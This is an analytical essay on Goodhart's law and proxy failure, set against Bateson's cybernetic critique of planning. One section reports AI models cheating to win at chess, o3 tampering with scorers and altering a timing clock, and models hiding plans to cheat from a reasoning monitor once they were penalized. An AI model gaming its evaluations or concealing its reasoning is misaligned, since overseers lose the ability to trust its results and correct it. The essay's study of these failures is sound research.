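In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures by cause into four types, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest applicant is unlikely to be the best player. To put this in numbers, suppose that the proxy is the goal, *G*, plus independent noise, *N*, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. For a candidate who scores *p* on the proxy,

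expected *G* = *p* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*N*))

If the two variances are equal, the expected goal value is *p*/2. A candidate who scores 2 has an expected goal value of 1, and the rest of the score is probably luck. High scorers still have higher expected goal values than low scorers, so selecting them does no harm, but anyone who expects their goal values to match their scores will be disappointed.

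*Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest type to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to discount each score for noise. Discounting doesn't change the ranking if every score is equally noisy, but it helps when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, a score of 2 on a test with a noise variance of 1 implies an expected goal value of 1, while a score of 1.5 on a test with a noise variance of 0.25 implies 1.2, so the lower scorer is the better choice.

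Extremal failure happens when selection goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed the proxy and the goal together. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage. Or suppose the goal equals *x* − *x*²/100, and people have only seen values of *x* between 0 and 10. Within that range *x* is a good proxy, differing from the goal by at most 1. But the goal peaks at 25 when *x* is 50 and falls to 0 when *x* is 100. More data from the usual range would reduce ordinary noise but might not reveal this bend in the curve.

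In causal failure, intervening changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal, or reveals that it was never causal. A planner may use a map of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but building many windmills there will slow the wind and make the map out of date, even if the planner understands the wind perfectly. In other cases, the proxy and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are both longer and better because they contain more information. Rewarding length then makes answers longer but no better.

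Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. In the usual story, the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant say only that this "supposedly" happened, and the police records in Washington are a better documented example. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish bounties, where the regulator creates the incentive, from cases where someone already has a different goal and exploits their knowledge of which measure the regulator will use.

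Several of these failures can occur together. If a government picks the police district with the lowest recorded crime as a model for the others, that district may have been lucky, may be cheating, or both.

### What happens to goods the proxy does not name

A proxy may measure some parts of a goal perfectly and omit the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. The model makes four main assumptions.

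1. The person is better off with more of any feature.
2. The features compete. There is a limit on what is possible, and more of any feature uses up some of the room.
3. Each feature has a floor below which it cannot fall.
4. The proxy rises with every feature it names and never changes, and the robot raises it as far as it will go.

If the robot settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. If one of these features were above its minimum, the robot could still raise the proxy by giving up a little of that feature to get more of one the proxy includes, so it would not have settled yet.

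Under the main theorem, the robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to or below any given level, however low, whatever the proxy, provided that at least one unnamed feature has a low enough minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds if and only if the feasible states that reach any given level of utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Given some further technical assumptions, diminishing returns produce this condition, because each extra unit of a named feature is worth less and less but still requires giving up something else.

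Suppose 100 units must be shared among four goods, and utility is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. An equal split gives the maximum utility, 4 × √25 = 20. Maximizing a proxy that includes only the first two goods leads to amounts of 50, 50, 0 and 0, with a utility of 14.1. The table follows a robot that starts with too little of those two goods and keeps adding to them. The last column shows the results if utility is the sum of natural logarithms instead.

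| Amounts of the four goods | Proxy (square roots of the first two) | Utility with square roots | Utility with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 40, 40 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 49, 49, 1, 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 |
| 49.99, 49.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 14.1 | 14.3 | −1.4 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | No lower limit |

Utility rises at first because the named goods were scarce, then falls after the equal split even though the proxy keeps rising. This widening gap between proxy and goal is called proxy drift. With square roots, the person loses at most about 30 per cent of the best possible result. With logarithms, the loss has no limit, because the logarithm of an amount falls without bound as the amount approaches zero. Between the third and fourth rows, the proxy gains almost nothing, while utility with logarithms falls by more than 9. Square roots suit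 goods that people can do without, while logarithms suit necessities such as water.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but give the system a proxy based on only the first two. True utility rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same eventually happens when the proxy is based on any other pair of these features.

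The theorem has limits that make it less alarming. It shows that harm comes eventually, but not how soon, and a real robot may stop long before then. It also depends on competition between the features. A hospital that cuts infections by washing hands more often loses a few minutes of staff time, but it gains on survival, cost and comfort, which the infection rate doesn't measure. In the model, such gains are possible only while there is still slack. Finally, the theorem allows the floors to be set as low as necessary to cause any given amount of harm. Real floors can't be chosen this way, and the damage depends on how bad life is when a particular feature reaches its floor.

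### Rare, large errors

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) return to the model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. They show that the effect of very strict selection depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. Tails are thin for heights, where nobody is five metres tall, and heavy for fortunes, where some people are thousands of times richer than the average.

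Comparing two candidates shows why tails matter. The good one has a goal value of 1, and the poor one has a goal value of 0. To reach a threshold of 10 on the proxy, the good candidate needs an error of at least 9, and the poor one needs an error of at least 10. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is to pass.

| Type of error | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
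| Normal (variance 1) | 17 | 110 | About 14,800 |
| Exponential (rate 1) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*^2.5) | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, a stricter threshold favours the good candidate more and more. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same however strict the threshold. With power-law errors, which have heavy tails, the advantage almost disappears, because an error of 10 is nearly as likely as an error of 9. A high score is then mostly due to luck.

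El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results follow this pattern. When the goal has a limited range and the error is exponential, selection improves the goal up to a point and then makes no further difference, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. The strong form occurs when the error follows a power law. The average goal value rises and then falls back to what random choice would have given. Among the candidates who pass, those with higher scores tend to be worse, because a poor candidate needed a bigger error to pass and large power-law errors tend to overshoot by more.

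For cases where a heavy tail does harm, they offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which is high by the standards of social science, one should not select more strictly than about the top half. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the guide does not apply everywhere. In one of their calculations, where the goal also had heavy tails, though thinner than those of the error, harm began only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

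El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the system underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version that scored best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. The example does show that even when a measure correlates well with a goal across all the options, the option that scores best on the measure can do badly on the goal.

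These calculations mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, however the two are related. If the error varies more, the expected goal can fall. Suppose a school gives most of its exam coaching to its weakest pupils. If the coaching moves marks by more than ability does, the pupils with the highest marks may be the weakest, even though neither ability nor the effect of coaching has a heavy tail.

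Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a "benign" form of the law, in which the correlation between the proxy and the goal disappears among the selected candidates while the average goal value keeps rising. Height may predict very little about playing ability among professional basketball players, but this doesn't show that their coaches were wrong to look for tall people. Strathern's sentence is true in this case because the proxy is no longer a good measure among those selected, but it still works as a target.

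In another of their cases, errors with thinner tails are worse than errors with heavier ones. The goal has an exponential distribution, the error follows a power law, and large errors go with low goal values. When the smallest possible error is 1, the average goal value above a high threshold *m* is about 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where a larger *b* means a thinner tail. At a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 when *b* is 3 and about 0.001 when *b* is 4. A planner therefore cannot judge whether a proxy is safe from the tails alone, and also has to know whether the errors are largest where the outcomes are worst.

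### Can anyone know where to stop?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI nobody can know in advance when more optimization will become harmful. They offer no new theorem. They reason that training never fully achieves its stated objective, because the model is finite, the data are a sample and the search for the best settings stops early. The stated objective also never quite captures what the developers want, so there is always an error between the proxy and the goal. Predicting when optimization will become harmful requires knowing the tails of that error. To find them, someone would have to write down the goal, and if they could do that they would not need a proxy. The authors conclude that developers need to limit optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

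The first half of this is hard to dispute. The second half goes further than the mathematics, because Maier and colleagues also call the strong form of the law a "plausible default" for such systems. They argue that an error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves free. That is a reason for concern, but more directions do not by themselves make the tails heavy, and unknown tails could be either thin or heavy. The proposed limit is also a problem because it needs a number, and someone who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell whether the limit lies before or after it.

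People who can't locate the point in advance may still notice when they reach it. A school that doubts its test scores, for example, can give a small sample of pupils a different and more thorough exam. This works if the harm builds up gradually and people can reverse it. Maier and colleagues doubt that these conditions will hold for AI systems that resist correction, but that is a claim about such systems and doesn't follow from Goodhart's law.

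### Proxy failure in biology and institutions

In 2023 the neuroscientist Yohan John and three colleagues proposed in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that these failures belong to a single class, which they call proxy failure, that extends well beyond economics and computing. In their scheme, a regulator has a goal it cannot observe directly, so it rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. Agents that raise the proxy do well whether or not they serve the goal, and this pressure tends to make the proxy a worse guide over time.

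John and his colleagues discuss the rat bounty in French colonial Hanoi, which is better documented than the cobra story. In 1902 the authorities paid for rats' tails. People cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed, and some set up rat farms. Another case is pregnancy. An embryo produces a hormone that keeps the pregnancy going, and a weak signal can lead to an early miscarriage. If the strength of the signal indicates how healthy an embryo is, then genes that make an embryo produce more of the hormone will spread whether or not they make it healthier. John and his colleagues apply the same scheme to peacocks' tails, to drugs that act on the brain's dopamine system, and to scientists whose careers depend on counts of papers and citations.

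The theory suggests that, if the pressure is real, proxies should become more exaggerated over time, and the regulator should keep adding checks that the agents then learn to get round. It also allows for proxies that last because they are too hard to fake. A peacock's large tail remains informative if only a healthy bird can grow and carry one. The title of their article calls proxy failure "an inherent risk", which is a weaker claim than Strathern's.

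The theory's breadth invites objections. Historians can learn the Hanoi officials' goal from their letters, but natural selection has no goal, so a biologist has to decide what a peahen's choice is "for" before saying that it has failed. An extravagant tail may be a success if she benefits from having sons who inherit it and attract mates. Addiction also fits the theory awkwardly, because a drug acts directly on the brain's signals, without agents competing to raise them. That makes it more like a broken gauge than a rat farm. Like Bateson's idea of self-correction, the theory can also explain almost any result after the fact, so it is most convincing where someone can name the regulator, the goal and the proxy beforehand and then measure all three.

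### Measurements from AI systems

Machine learning allows this kind of measurement, because researchers can set the true goal themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large model stood in for human judges and its scores served as the goal. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate those scores and used them as proxies. In the simplest method, a language model wrote many answers and the researchers kept the one that the proxy scored highest. The gain in the true score followed a curve:

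*gain* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given proxy. The gain peaks when *d* reaches *a*/(2*b*) and falls back to zero at *a*/*b*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.1, the gain peaks at a *d* of 10 and is gone by 20. With larger proxies, more optimization was possible before the true score fell.

According to the study, its models were unlikely to manipulate the proxy on purpose because they were not capable enough, and its curves might break down once models could do so. By 2025 AI systems were regularly exploiting the way people scored them. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to win at chess against a strong program. Once the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the software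 to register a win.

In 2025 METR, an American organization that tests AI systems, measured how often o3 did something similar. It found tampering or other cheating in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought that much of the difference arose because the model could often see the whole scoring program on the research tasks. In one attempt at making a program run faster, o3 altered the clock that timed it. The counts include only the cheating that METR noticed.

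Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix the problem by using a second model to read the written reasoning of a model in training and flag any plan to cheat. This worked well as long as they only monitored the reasoning. When they also penalized the model for writing down such plans, the absence of a written plan became a target and stopped being a useful proxy for honest work. The model learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning and in many cases went on cheating.

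By 2026, a measurement of a model's ability could depend heavily on how cheating was scored. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not regard either figure as robust. Someone who wants to know what the model can do without cheating would prefer the lower figure, but even that may be too low, because the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on properly if cheating had not been possible.

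These cases are good evidence for the adversarial and causal types of failure. They are weaker evidence for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because a model that alters a clock gains a false score without necessarily using up anything else that people value. Researchers also select for cheating to some extent, since they build tasks to find it and write about the models that do it.

### When optimizing a proxy does no harm

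Most people who use a proxy avoid what happened to the officials in Hanoi, often because they stop early. In the example with four goods, the robot that began at 10, 10, 40 and 40 made the person better off until it reached an equal split, because its proxy included the two scarce goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the proxy includes the features that matter most at the margin, and the robot does not waste resources, optimizing the proxy by a small enough amount leaves the person better off. Once the goods in the proxy are no longer scarce, optimizing it further starts to do harm.

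A proxy is also safe if optimizing it leaves the unnamed features unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in this case, if the proxy values the named features as the person does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Replacing CFCs came close, because people kept their refrigerators, but some substitutes had side effects.

Selecting on an imperfect proxy does no harm if its errors have thin tails and are not strongly negatively correlated with the goal. The expected value of the goal then keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even if it rises only half as much as the score. Selection is also safer when cheating is harder than doing the job. A government can reduce its count of polio cases by hiding them, but sewage testing makes this difficult, and vaccinating children is a surer way to lower the count.

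Among the studies of Goodhart's law that *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) reviews, the one by Karwowski and colleagues comes closest to measuring how often these conditions fail. They trained simple learning systems on proxies in a large number of small simulated environments and tracked the true reward. In about a fifth of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy was still improving. The researchers chose the environments and proxies themselves, so this figure is not an estimate for schools, central banks or commercial AI. Still, in most of their experiments, the systems optimized an imperfect proxy to the end without making the true reward fall.

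## Where Bateson's argument and Goodhart's law agree and differ

Karwowski's learning systems failed because they were working towards the wrong number. The farmer in the pest model had the right goal, fewer pests, but he got more of them because his spray also killed their predators. In both cases, changing a few chosen variables harms others that nobody is watching. These are the predators in the farmer's field and the goods that the proxy leaves out in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

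The two cases differ in whether the harm shows up in the planner's own figures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot trades away the goods its proxy leaves out while the proxy keeps rising, so the planner sees excellent figures. In the farmer's field, the loss of predators leads to more pests, so the farmer's own figures eventually get worse.

### Four cases

Someone can make either mistake without the other, as this table shows.

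| | The plan allows for every loop that matters | The plan ignores a loop that matters |
|---|---|---|
| The measure matches the goal | A thermostat | Spraying to lower the number of pests |
| The measure differs from the goal | Choosing the top scorer on a noisy test | Paying for insects killed |

If the farmer counts every pest correctly and cares only about their number, his measure is the same as his goal, so Goodhart's law does not apply. Spraying at a rate of 0.3 still raises the average number of pests from 50 to 80.

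The farmer may have used a proxy by judging the season by its first week, when the pests did drop, as some farmers probably do. But a farmer who never looks at the weekly count, and simply believes that spraying will lower the season's average, makes the same mistake because his forecast is wrong. If forecasts count as proxies too, then every plan that fails through a wrong forecast is an example of Goodhart's law, and the law no longer has much to do with measurement.

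Goodhart's law, unlike Bateson's argument, also covers choosing the top scorer on a single noisy test. The winner's score overstates his ability because luck helped him, but choosing him doesn't change the test or the candidates. It also harms no one, since he is still the candidate most likely to be the best.

A room with a thermostat usually has neither problem. The thermometer measures what the people in the room want to control, and the designer built the feedback loop deliberately. But either problem is easy to introduce. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermometer, the reading stays at the target while the room goes cold. If someone sets a heater to keep the room above 22 degrees and an air conditioner to keep it below 20, the two machines will keep working against each other even if both thermometers are accurate.

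A government that pays a farmer for each pest his spray kills combines the two mistakes. Over a season, the number of kills is a terrible measure of pest control, although it looks perfect on the day he sprays because each kill leaves one fewer pest in the field. If the spray kills both species at a rate *s*, the average number of pests in the model is (0.5 + *s*)/0.01, and the spray kills *s* times that number per unit of time, so both increase with *s*.

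| Spray rate | Average pests | Average predators | Pests the spray kills per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 7 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 110 | 4 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 1 | 126 |

Doubling the rate from 0.3 to 0.6 nearly triples the payment, because the farmer kills a larger share of a larger population. An official who saw only the last column would think the programme was going very well.

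Paying the farmer for each kill would be a bad idea even without predators. Suppose only the food supply limits the pests, which breed at a rate of 1 when they are scarce and stop increasing at 200. A constant spray that kills each pest at a rate *s* leaves 200(1 − *s*) pests and kills 200*s*(1 − *s*) of them per unit of time. More spraying always leaves fewer pests in this field, as the farmer expects, so only the measure is at fault. Kills peak at 50 per unit of time, when *s* is 0.5. A farmer paid for each kill would therefore spray no more than that and keep 100 pests alive to breed more.

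The rat bounty in colonial Hanoi had both faults, and it also involved cheating, since the catchers understood the loop and made money from it. The farmer in the model doesn't cheat and may not know why his payments are rising, so a kill count can mislead an official even when everyone is honest.

### What a perfect measure would cure

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. If the measure is the goal, no such relationship can collapse. A perfect measure would therefore prevent the effect, as long as it stayed perfect when people had reasons to tamper with it.

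An accurate count would help the farmer less, because it tells him that the pests have increased but not why. If he suspects the spray, he can stop and watch the average return to 50. If he has never thought about predators, he may just as reasonably conclude that he sprayed too little and double the dose, which raises the average from 80 to 110. Each accurate count then leads him to spray more and do more harm, making him part of a positive feedback loop.

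Bateson also doubted that people take in accurate reports that upset them. In London, he said that people are self-correcting systems too, and that they keep their own opinions steady, among other things. Unwelcome information can end up "framed like a pearl so that it doesn't make a nuisance of itself". He gave no evidence for this, but it fits the way China's leaders treated Zhu Xi's warning about the sparrows.

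Bateson came closest to discussing measures in a remark about Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Goebbels thought he could control German public opinion, but he needed spies to tell him what people were saying about his propaganda, and he then had to respond to their reports. Bateson concluded that simple one-way control is impossible. His argument holds even if all the spies are honest, though Campbell's law implies that they would probably tell Goebbels what he wanted to hear. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one can control something while responding to it, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

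### Power and predictions

Both accounts suggest that more power does more damage. Manheim and Garrabrant write that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they think AI makes the problem critical. Bateson worried about aircraft, weapons and pesticides for a similar reason.

This is often but not always true. In the pest model, each 0.1 increase in the spray rate adds 10 pests to the average, until the average approaches 150. But above a rate of 1, the farmer gets the clean field he wanted. Stricter selection on a test with normally distributed noise also keeps finding better candidates.

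Disturbing a living system can also do great damage with very little power. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria, released about two dozen European rabbits so he would have something to hunt. He was hardly optimizing anything, but little in Australia kept the rabbits' numbers down, and within about 50 years they had spread across much of the continent.

The two accounts also lead an observer to look for different things. If Bateson is right, the harm travels through feedback loops, so it may arrive late and fall on what the planner was trying to improve. It may also get worse when the planner stops, as it does for a heavy drinker who suddenly quits. Speaking of President Johnson's troubles in Vietnam, Bateson said that such situations "inevitably" shorten the time span of planning, so that people sacrifice long-term wisdom to expediency. Each failure would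 then make the next plan narrower. "Inevitably" is too strong, because governments responded to the Antarctic ozone hole with a treaty that has lasted for decades.

Goodhart's law predicts disappointment even from a single choice that sets off no feedback, and the size of the disappointment follows from how much the goal and the noise vary. Under the law, figures should also become less reliable once someone attaches a reward or a threat to them, so an observer knows when to be suspicious. In Washington, the law would have given someone a reason to check how the police were valuing stolen goods, which Bateson's argument would not have done.

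### The body's own proxy

Breathing shows that proxies themselves are not the fault in Goodhart's law. The carbon dioxide signal that Bateson admired is a proxy for the body's supply of oxygen. It works partly because the body keeps carbon dioxide within a narrow range instead of pushing it as low as possible, since too little is also harmful. The breath that removes carbon dioxide also brings in oxygen, so the signal normally improves only when the oxygen supply does. A diver who breathes hard before a dive breaks that connection. A worker who climbs into a tank of nitrogen breaks it by accident. He keeps breathing out carbon dioxide, so he faints without feeling short of air. A proxy can therefore also fail without anyone optimizing it, because the surroundings have changed.

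Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, had a general theory of such signals, which he called "vicarious selectors". Taste, for example, stands in for natural selection when an animal spits out a bitter berry whose poison might have killed it. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses Campbell's theory to explain where values come from. He describes these selectors as proxies and accepts that they sometimes fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. He argues that they are still more reliable than test scores or publication counts because natural selection removes animals whose selectors systematically mislead them, and because it has added many partly independent selectors over time without combining them into a single score.

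The second reason is more convincing. For example, the body has separate sensors for low oxygen, which act as a backup at high altitude. The first reason covers only dangers that killed enough of an animal's ancestors before they could breed, and nitrogen tanks are too recent to have done that.

Heylighen also draws on the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal meant keeping many connected variables within limits. This resembles Bateson's idea of a self-correcting system. It differs sharply from the assumption in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that a person is always better off with more of every good. People need many goods, such as salt and warmth, only up to a point, and a robot that kept each of these within limits would have no reason to sacrifice everything else for more.

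Researchers who work on proxy failure do not claim that every proxy must break down either. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) note in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that the failure is often only partial, and a University of Bonn summary of their work (2023) lists competitive markets among the things that limit it.

### Does Goodhart's law already contain Bateson's point?

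Bateson's argument is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure, in which the regulator's own intervention makes the measure a worse guide to the goal. The regulator may act on something that influences both the measure and the goal. For example, if a teacher trains pupils in general exam technique, two tests that used to give similar results may agree less closely. The regulator may also act on a link in the causal chain between the goal and the measure, or change the measure directly, as a teacher does by altering grades.

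In the simple models of all three, the regulator sets a variable to some value and it stays there. Bateson was concerned with systems that respond to the regulator's changes. The farmer can set his spray rate but not the number of pests, because the pests and predators go on affecting each other. Manheim and Garrabrant's windmills form a loop, since they slow the wind that drives them, but the three models leave such loops out.

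Manheim and Garrabrant's definition also requires a proxy that differs from the goal, so it does not cover the farmer who counts his pests perfectly. But it is broader than Bateson's argument in another way, because they say a causal failure can occur without any mistake or uncertainty, whereas Bateson's planner always has a false picture. They attribute the mistakes they do discuss to missing knowledge, too little data or a lack of foresight. Bateson tried to explain why planners lack foresight. Experiments only partly support his explanation, but Manheim and Garrabrant offer no alternative.

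Goodhart's original sentence is closer to Bateson's argument than the popular version is. It describes a statistical regularity that collapses when someone uses it for control, and Bateson's "B leads to C" is often such a regularity. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart was not objecting to targets in general, and that his job would hardly have allowed him to.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate recommended content using a measure that includes a feedback loop. A user's taste at any moment is an average of his original taste and everything the system has shown him. The original taste counts as much as *α* items, so after 100 items its share of the average is *α*/(*α* + 100). The measure is calculated with *α* = 50, which gives the original taste a third of the weight, but the true *α* is 5, which gives it less than 5 per cent. The original taste used in the measure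 is correct, and with the right *α* the measure would equal the goal. Its only error is to underestimate the loop's effect, so in this case Bateson's argument and Goodhart's law describe the same mistake.

The simulation is poor evidence of how much harm such a loop does. Satisfaction rises so steeply as an item approaches the user's taste that a single perfect match is worth 100,000 points, while the best version of the system scored only 56,539 points over all 100 items. A few close matches can decide which version wins, so the low score of the version chosen using the measure may be due as much to this scoring rule as to the loop.

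El-Mhamdi and Hoang also argue more generally that developers often test an algorithm on fixed data, but once people use it, it changes what they do and therefore the data it receives. This feedback can produce heavy-tailed errors, which can make strict selection harmful. If so, the loops that Bateson described would be one source of the worst failures under Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this discussion somewhat speculative, because most of their theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, and here it probably is not. Many loops would have the opposite effect, since negative feedback, like that of a well-adjusted governor, makes errors smaller.

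### Did Bateson influence the later authors?

There is no sign that Campbell or Goodhart knew of Bateson's lecture, though either could have, since he gave it two years before Campbell's first warning and eight years before Goodhart's. Manheim and Garrabrant relate Goodhart's law to the work of Campbell and Lucas, as do El-Mhamdi and Hoang, but neither pair includes Bateson in its account of the idea's origins. John and colleagues list more than a hundred works, including two on cybernetics, but none by Bateson.

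Strathern is the most likely link between Bateson and Goodhart's law, because she is an anthropologist who worked in New Guinea, where Bateson did the research for *Naven*. The abstract of Strathern (1997) includes the phrase "runaway character of assessment practices". But "runaway" is a common word that may not come from Bateson, and she credits the law to Goodhart by way of Hoskin.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are linked to the Macy circle through Wiener. Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's 1960 warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), a widely read book on alignment. Ashby is another link, since he spoke at the 1952 Macy conference and both Heylighen and John and colleagues cite his work. Some of the resemblance between Bateson's argument and later work on proxies may therefore come from their shared roots in cybernetics. Guddemi, who admires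 Bateson's 1968 paper, wrote in 2010 that its analysis had received little attention since it appeared. Unless someone finds a citation that connects them, Bateson's argument counts as a parallel to Goodhart's law rather than an influence on it.

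## Companies and AI systems that maximize one thing

Bateson's 1968 paper comes closest to Goodhart's subject in paragraph 18, where he turns from individuals to organizations. Over the previous hundred years, he wrote, society had filled with "self-maximizing entities" such as companies, political parties, unions and nations. The law treats many of them much like persons, but Bateson thought they were made only of parts of persons. When a Mr. Smith enters his company's boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the purposes of the company or of the department he represents. Ideally for the company, he would act as "a pure, uncorrected consciousness". Bateson added that this was "mercifully" not entirely possible, so some decisions still drew on wider and wiser parts of the mind.

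Such companies are older than the hundred years Bateson gave them. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, was collecting taxes in Bengal when a famine killed millions there around 1770. But an experiment from the 1970s suggests that Bateson was largely right about Mr. Smith, his example of a board member. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, J. Scott Armstrong (1977) asked groups to play the board of a drug company whose product was killing some of its users. None of the 57 groups given the standard instructions withdrew the drug, and 79 per cent tried to stop the government from banning it. When Armstrong asked other people to judge the same conduct from outside, 97 per cent called it irresponsible. He then told some boards to represent customers and employees as well as shareholders, and gave them figures for the effects on each group. The share that tried to stop a ban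 fell to under a quarter. No patients depended on these decisions, and many of the players were students, but changing the role and the figures still changed what similar people were willing to do.

Narrow roles can also protect people. A judge should set aside his friendships in court, and an official who issues building permits should ignore which applicants he likes. Whether Mr. Smith's narrowness does harm depends on whether someone else looks after what he leaves out.

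### A good with no best amount

In *Mind and Nature* (1979), Bateson argued that everything good for a living creature has a best amount. One of his examples was calcium, which the body needs but which is toxic in excess. An adult needs roughly 1,000 milligrams a day and runs some risk above about 2,500. He thought the same was true of oxygen, food and even psychotherapy. But he wrote that more money is "supposedly always better" than less, so people prefer 1,001 dollars to 1,000. Bateson suspected that too much money might also be toxic to its owners.

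Negative feedback needs a best amount, a level at which the correction changes direction. When calcium in the blood falls too low, the body takes more from food and bone, and when it rises too high, the body does the reverse. A company that always prefers more profit has no such level, so whatever stops it has to come from outside, from customers, rivals, workers or the law.

Preferring more money is less foolish than Bateson makes it sound. Having an extra dollar rarely hurts, because someone with enough calcium can spend it on shoes, and someone with enough shoes can save it or give it away. But earning it may hurt people. A factory might use up clean water or its workers' sleep to make that dollar, and people need a certain amount of both.

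### Prices, law and elections

The obvious objection to paragraph 18 is that prices, competition, law and elections may hold companies in check, as the species in an oak wood keep one another in check.

Prices can work like the governor on a steam engine. Suppose pork costs 4 dollars more than usual, farmers raise five extra pigs the next year for each dollar of difference, and every ten extra pigs lower the price by a dollar. The 20 extra pigs bring the price to 2 dollars below usual. A year later it is 1 dollar above, and the difference keeps shrinking, even though every farmer wants to make as much money as possible. If the farmers react three times as strongly, the price goes from 4 dollars above usual to 6 below and then 9 above, much as an engine's speed swings when its governor overcorrects. Real pork prices have often swung up and down over several years.

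*The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an online essay, gives an example of what happens without this loop. Thieves in the Soviet Union often stole windscreen wipers, and drivers had trouble replacing them. Central planners decided how many of each product to make. They may have wanted every driver to have wipers, but they had no easy way of knowing how many drivers lacked them, and a factory manager could not profit by making more.

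Prices leave out costs that neither the buyer nor the seller pays, such as the damage from polluting a river. Competition can also discourage firms from preventing that damage. Suppose several firms sell a product for 100 that costs 96 to make, and a filter that would keep the river clean adds 5. If only one firm fits the filter, it loses 1 on every sale, even if its whole board wants a clean river. *corporations as paperclip profit maximizers*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes similar pressure from investors, who can replace or buy out executives who neglect short-term returns. In August 2019 the heads of nearly 200 large American companies signed a statement promising to deliver value to workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, but shareholders still elected the companies' directors.

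A law that requires every firm to fit the filter removes the problem, because firms can then raise their prices to cover the cost. Voters can demand such a law. But companies, unlike snails hunted by thrushes, can use lobbying and advertising to influence the people who are supposed to correct them, as tobacco companies did for decades.

The objection refutes the idea that companies will always run away, but it means people's safety depends on feedback loops that companies have a reason to weaken. In paragraph 18, Bateson looked for correction in love, art, religion and contact with nature, but did not mention prices or courts.

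### Mary Catherine Bateson on gadgets and ignorance

Bateson's daughter, who had recorded the 1968 conference, discussed the cybernetic revolution in a 2018 Edge interview, *How To Be a Systems Thinker*. She said that it had a computer science side and a systems theory side, and that its tragedy was the neglect of systems theory. "We chose marketable gadgets in preference to a deeper understanding," she said. This fits paragraph 18, since a company can sell a gadget more easily than an understanding of the climate. But computers are also tools for understanding. Climate scientists need fast ones, and so did Lansing and Kremer when they simulated the rice terraces of Bali.

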